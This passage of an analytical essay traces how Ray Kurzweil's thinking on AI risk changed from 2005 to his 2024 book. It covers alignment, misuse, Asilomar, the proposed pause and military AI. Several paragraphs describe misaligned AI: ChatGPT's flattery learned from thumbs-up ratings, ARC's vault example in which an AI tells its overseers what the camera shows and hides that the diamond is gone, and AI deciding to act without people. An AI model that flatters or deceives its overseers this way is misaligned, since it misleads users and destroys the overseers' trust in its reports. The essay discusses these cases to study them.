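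Kurzweil answers this kind of worry by defining "human" broadly. In 2005 he counted any machine intelligence derived from our civilisation as human. In 2017 he described humans as the species that changes itself and goes beyond its limitations, and in 2026 he again called expanding how we think "the definition of humans". But if everything that grows out of us is human by definition, AI will have human values whatever its goals are. The claim is then true by definition, so it cannot reassure anyone who asks how AI will treat the people alive today.

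Fortune identifies Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense, a brain-computer interface company, so he also has a professional connection to this part of his forecast.

### Many hands and a few laboratories

Wide distribution does not depend on the merger. If nearly everybody has AI, no small group can easily use it to dominate the rest. Kurzweil also believes that people are becoming more peaceful. In the 2014 essay he relied on *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), in which the psychologist Steven Pinker documents a long decline in violence. Kurzweil's summary was that the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor of hundreds in six centuries, and that murder had also become far rarer.

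A long decline in violence can include terrible interruptions. Kurzweil told his 2017 audience that the Second World War killed 50 million people and that technology had made it worse. He also said that neither world war visibly affected his curve of computing power. He offered this as proof that the curve is reliable, but it creates a problem for his argument about values. If computing advances at the same pace in good times and bad, superhuman AI could arrive during a bad period, and an AI that reflects its makers would reflect them as they were then.

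In his 2005 review, Hibbard objected to the word "us", asking "But which of us?" His answer was the wealthy and powerful first, and everybody else later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. Without regulation, he expected AI to extend existing military and economic competition until the gap in intelligence between some people and others was wider than the present gap between people and their pets. He added that one could defend unregulated nuclear weapons in the same way, since "we" build and control those too. He also noted that Kurzweil did not always favour openness. In the same month as the review, Kurzweil and Joy had argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

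Kurzweil's answer to the worry about the wealthy is that prices fall. He said in 2017 that only the rich can afford a new technology while it works badly, and that it is "virtually free" by the time it works well. He gave the example of smartphones, of which there were then three billion, and he supported open-source software and data as a way to spread AI further. His forecast has held up well as far as use is concerned, with OpenAI reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Nuclear weapons were never so widely available, so Hibbard's comparison is a poor fit for everyday AI.

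It fits the most powerful AI better. People who use ChatGPT do not decide how OpenAI trains it, and they do not have the company's best models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news outlet Axios in November, that both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. A handful of organisations therefore hold the strongest systems, which is closer to the film plot Kurzweil dismissed in 2014 than he expected. Those systems have also not passed through the market filter he relied on in 2005.

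Falling prices cannot solve this problem while the companies hold the models back. If the employees are right about the danger, releasing the models would give dangerous abilities to a billion people, including some who want to do harm. But keeping them in the laboratory leaves a few companies with an advantage over everyone else. Kurzweil's argument assumes that wide distribution makes AI safer, but it may make these models more dangerous.

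In the same Fortune feature, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raises a version of Hibbard's question when he asks "aligned to whose values?" and what should happen if different parts of humanity disagree. Pointing out that many people use the technology, or that people made it, does not settle the question. Institutions are how people who disagree reach binding decisions, so Kurzweil's most useful answer is the one he gave in 2014, when he put governance and social institutions ahead of every other safeguard. That position was closer to Hibbard's call for collectively agreed regulation of AI than Kurzweil's 2005 defense of the free market had been.

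## 2024: alignment and misalignment in The Singularity Is Nearer

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) has a 20-page chapter, "Peril", on threats ranging from nuclear weapons and engineered viruses to nanobots and AI. He still expects AI to share human values and still calls better institutions the most important safeguard. But he now also wants AI systems that are "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing", and he describes what could go wrong in alignment researchers' terms.

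### Asilomar and the proposed pause

Kurzweil takes his model for making a technology safe from biology. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genetic material from different organisms. In 2017 Kurzweil attended a conference on AI at Asilomar, which led to a list of 23 principles. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay for Time adapted from the book, writes that some of these principles have greatly influenced AI laboratories and governments. He quotes two, under which there should be an explanation when an AI system causes harm and when it takes part in a court's decision. He sees both reflected in the voluntary commitments that leading technology companies made in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order later that year.

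Under another of the principles, on value alignment, designers should be able to assure people that a highly autonomous AI will keep to human values for as long as it runs. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that nobody could absolutely ensure this, but he now seems to treat it as a standard to work towards. *The Singularity Is a Mirror* (Morgan, 2025) reports that Kurzweil argues in his chapter on peril that people can train AI to be moral and democratic.

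In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2017 conference, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the signatories included Musk and Wozniak. Kurzweil did not sign, and in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical and that anyone who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He also feared for research in medicine, education and renewable energy. He thought people could meet the signatories' concerns "in a more tailored way", but he gave no details.

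These are largely the reasons he had given Bill Joy for rejecting broad relinquishment. The worry about rivals is serious, because a pause that only some laboratories observe mainly changes who leads. The complaint about vagueness is easier to answer, because a government can limit the computing power used in training. Biden's order, which Kurzweil cites with approval, used a similar threshold, requiring companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations.

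The precedent from biology that Kurzweil uses as a model also included a pause. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain risky experiments, and researchers waited until the Asilomar meeting had agreed on rules. The pause was narrow, which fits Kurzweil's preference for giving up particular applications rather than whole fields. It was also easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be, since most of those involved were academics who knew one another and had no products to sell.

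### Misuse and misalignment

A 2025 review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sets out the three dangers that Kurzweil sees in superintelligent AI:

- **Misuse:** the AI does what its operators want, and the operators want to harm others.
- **Outer misalignment:** the programmers mean well, but what they tell the AI to do does not match what they want.
- **Inner misalignment:** the AI learns methods of reaching its goal that lead to undesirable behaviour.

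Kurzweil's example of a technology open to misuse is a drone that carries medicine to a hospital cut off by rain and could later carry a bomb to the same hospital. OpenAI's flattering version of ChatGPT was a mild case of outer misalignment, since the company wanted helpful answers but trained the model partly to collect thumbs-up ratings. Inner misalignment could occur in a program trained to recognise skin cancer from photographs in which doctors have usually laid a ruler beside the cancers. The goal is right and the program scores well in training, but it may have learned to look for rulers, and would then miss cancers in clinics that don't use rulers.

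Alignment researchers usually define inner misalignment in terms of aims rather than methods. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asks whether each proposal's training goal is good, and then whether the trained system will pursue it. A system might fail the second test while behaving perfectly, because good behaviour during training happens to serve some other aim it has. The reviewer's paraphrase of Kurzweil does not clearly cover this case, which is the hardest to detect.

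Even so, the division is an advance on 2005, when Kurzweil's argument about protection focused on an AI intent on destroying people. He can now describe a disaster that nobody intended, including the AI. The division also exposes a limit in his remedies. Wide distribution can stop a small group from using AI to dominate everybody else, but it merely spreads the fault when a billion people use the same misaligned model.

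Military AI raises the risks of both misuse and misalignment. Kurzweil gives the example of a system authorised to "stop an incoming nuclear attack". An AI general enough to succeed could also be used to attack, and it is unclear how much freedom it should have in choosing its methods. The Cato Institute's reviewer complains that Kurzweil recommends AI for nuclear command and control without addressing the risk that the AI itself might start a war. In the Time essay, Kurzweil does raise the question of how much freedom to give the AI, but he leaves it open.

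Kurzweil is sceptical about banning autonomous weapons. If an enemy sent an army of intelligent machines, he asks, wouldn't you want your side to have better ones? He thinks this is the main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has made little headway. By 2024 every major military power except China had declined to endorse it, and China had said that it opposed only the use of such weapons, not their development. Kurzweil also praises the Asilomar principle that states should avoid an arms race in these weapons, though his question about the enemy army helps explain why they probably won't avoid one.

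He expects the same pressure to affect superintelligence, which could be decisive in war and enormously profitable. A race would make misuse more likely, and competitors might neglect alignment. It would also weaken his argument from the market, because the customers in an arms race are governments, and a defence ministry that fears falling behind may accept a system it would otherwise send back for more work.

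### Human control and decisions nobody can follow

In early 2023 the United States urged other countries to keep nuclear weapons under ultimate human control. Kurzweil doubts that the phrase will keep a clear meaning. If an officer who has merged with AI approves a missile strike, it may be impossible to tell whether a human made the decision. Kurzweil therefore advises against relying on the "unstable distinction between humans and AI" and wants people to focus on making the systems safe.

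In 2005, Kurzweil treated the merger of humans with AI as a reason to expect that AI would have our values. In the 2024 book's passage on human control, the merger makes alignment more urgent, because any fault in the AI will become part of the person who joins with it. People therefore have to get the AI's values right before they merge with it.

Kurzweil also doubts that explanations will be enough. If a program that played the board game Go far better than any human explained its moves, he writes, even the best human player would not entirely grasp them without a cybernetic enhancement. He expects the same to be true of most decisions by a superintelligent AI. The Asilomar principle on courts calls for an explanation that a "competent human authority" can audit, but if Kurzweil is right, no human without such an enhancement will be competent to audit most of these decisions.

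But people can sometimes check an answer without understanding how anyone found it. A beginner who can't follow a Go champion's strategy can still learn to count the final score. One of the proposals that Hubinger assesses, AI safety via debate, builds on this idea. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. If one claims that a certain move wins a game of Go, the other offers a reply meant to refute the claim, and they continue that single line of play to a position the judge can score without understanding the rest of the game. The method is harder to apply to an economic policy, whose results may take decades to appear. A judge may also prefer the more persuasive AI to the truthful one.

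Kurzweil sees promise in a different line of research, called eliciting latent knowledge. It aims to ensure that an AI answers questions with all the relevant information it has, instead of what it predicts people want to hear. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that described the problem in 2021, illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera.

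Suppose the owners train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" on 1,000 cases in which they know the truth. An AI that reports what it knows will get all 1,000 right. So will an AI that reports what a person looking at the camera picture would believe, because the picture is accurate in these cases. Then a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. Both AIs have worked out that the diamond is gone, but the first answers "no" and the second answers "yes". The owners cannot tell from the training results which kind of AI they have. More cases of the same sort won't help, because the owners can mark an answer only when they already know whether it is correct.

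A solution would be very valuable, but it would address dishonesty, not the difficulty in the Go example. An honest AI can tell its owners that the diamond is gone, but they may not understand an honest answer about a plan that no human can follow. As of late 2026, no method reliably shows whether an advanced model has told its overseers everything relevant that it knows.

### What Kurzweil kept from 2005

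Despite this new material, Kurzweil kept the central passage of 2005 almost intact. He again writes that each step towards superintelligence needs market acceptance, and that AI will reflect our values because it will be us. He now qualifies both claims slightly, calling the argument from the market "one hopeful argument" and saying that AI will be us "in an important sense". The sentence that puts governance and social institutions first comes from his 2014 essay, as does most of the paragraph about the "moral imperative" to realise AI's promise.

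His attitude to technical work has changed more. In 2005 he wrote that no purely technical strategy was workable, and he named no design feature that might help. He now recommends a specific research programme, though he does not suggest that it will be enough. This fits the milder reading of his earlier claim, that technical work is necessary but not sufficient.

He has also become warmer towards governments. In 2005 he had contrasted the open market with secretive government programmes. In 2024 he was encouraged that 28 countries had promised at the Bletchley summit in Britain to prioritise safe AI, that the European Union had passed its AI Act and that the United Nations had adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI, though he added that much would depend on how governments carried these measures out. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Kurzweil had also mentioned,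 in January 2025. The European law came into force in August 2024, with most of its duties to follow in stages.

Kurzweil accepts that early regulation will contain mistakes and says the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn. This approach is sensible for faults that become apparent and can be repaired, but it does not fit a self-improving AI that nobody can withdraw.

The time for learning may also be shorter than Kurzweil once thought. In 2005 he expected a period of consolidation after machines reached the human level. Ralph Losey, who reviewed the new book for JD Supra, a legal publisher, reports that Kurzweil now expects a "sudden explosion of knowledge" at that point, with AI jumping to "profoundly superhuman" ability. Kurzweil still puts the Singularity at 2045, because it depends on nanotechnology to join people's brains to AI. Until then, people may therefore live alongside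 much stronger AI than his 2005 timetable implied.

Kurzweil comes close to this problem in the last chapter, an imaginary dialogue with Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. As Losey tells it, she suggests that AI may find people too slow to deal with and decide to do everything itself. Kurzweil answers that people can use immersive virtual reality to keep up until nanobots speed up their brains. His answer addresses the speed of communication but not what the AI would want, which was also part of Cassandra's question. Faster communication would not give the AI a reason to keep consulting people.

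### "Regardless of our values"

Near the end of the Time essay, Kurzweil admits that AI will enhance our intelligence "regardless of our values", so people can use it for both promise and peril. This is hard to reconcile with his statement a few paragraphs earlier that AI will reflect our values.

The two statements are compatible if AI reflects the values of whoever is using it. AI would then help a doctor to cure people, but it would also help a terrorist to kill them, so the claim that AI will reflect our values is not reassuring. This reading also depends on the AI doing what its user wants, so it leaves out both kinds of misalignment.

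Kurzweil's next sentence suggests that he sees the difficulty. He wants people to work for a world in which AI is "broadly distributed", so that its effects express the values of all humanity. That work would be unnecessary if AI reflected those values simply because it grew out of our civilisation. He had presented this outcome as a forecast, but here it is a political aim that people could fail to achieve.

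Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, quotes the same sentence from the book with "equally distributed" in place of "broadly distributed". The difference matters because chatbots with more than a billion users are broadly distributed, but the powers of AI are not equally distributed while a few companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

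Kurzweil cites nuclear weapons as evidence that people can handle such power. When he was young, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and it has not happened. According to the Cato Institute's review, the number of active warheads has fallen from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440. This is an achievement, but it gives little support to his case for distribution, because nuclear restraint has depended on a handful of governments controlling the weapons and trying hard to keep them from everyone else. It is also evidence only about misuse, since a warhead has no goals that its makers could get wrong.

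### Politics and the pace of change

Most of the book's reviewers think Kurzweil takes the dangers too lightly, and several criticize his treatment of politics. Honigmann calls him "a master of all sciences except politics". Kurzweil writes that fears of a wealthy elite hoarding the new abundance rest on a misunderstanding, and Honigmann asks whether he has ever met any of the wealthy elite. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* finds a "general lack of suspicion" about the motives of states and companies. The Cato Institute's reviewer shares Kurzweil's dislike of precautionary regulation but worries that his view is naive, because governments may use AI to watch and censor their citizens.

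This criticism is stronger than it would have been in 2005, because Kurzweil now says that governance and institutions matter more than any other safeguard. He therefore needs to explain how they would restrain the people who control the most powerful AI. In the Time essay he lists declarations and laws and hopes that they will work. Rich (2024), in a *New York Times* review reprinted in the blog post *New Book*, quotes Kurzweil's general view of risk, "As this technology becomes more prevalent, society will adapt," and comments that optimism taken this far "becomes fatalism".

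Joshua Huminski, in the Diplomatic Courier, accuses Kurzweil of waving the dangers away with a magic wand. This is unfair, because Kurzweil states the problem plainly in the passages on the arms race and on decisions that nobody can understand. Huminski's objection about speed is better. Kurzweil takes comfort from how societies recovered from earlier upheavals, but he also predicts that AI will bring change faster than anything before it. If he is right about the pace, those recoveries are a poor guide, because people had decades to adapt.

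Morgan thinks human nature is much darker than Kurzweil admits and that its good and bad sides are inseparable. His main evidence is abortion, which will persuade only readers who share his view of it. But his general point does not depend on that example, and Kurzweil concedes much of that point when he writes that AI will enhance our intelligence whatever our values are.

While promoting the book, Kurzweil returned to his older, simpler theme. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he wrote that AI is evolving from within us and "will reflect our humanity". In an interview with the radio programme Science Friday, he predicted that people will accept a wireless link between their brains and the cloud. They say now that they never would, he argued, but 20 years ago they didn't expect to carry phones either.

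Kurzweil expects people to get used to a device that they now say they would refuse. He may well be right, but this undermines his argument that market acceptance can keep AI friendly. That argument holds only if people refuse products that are bad for them, and people can get used to harmful products as well as good ones.
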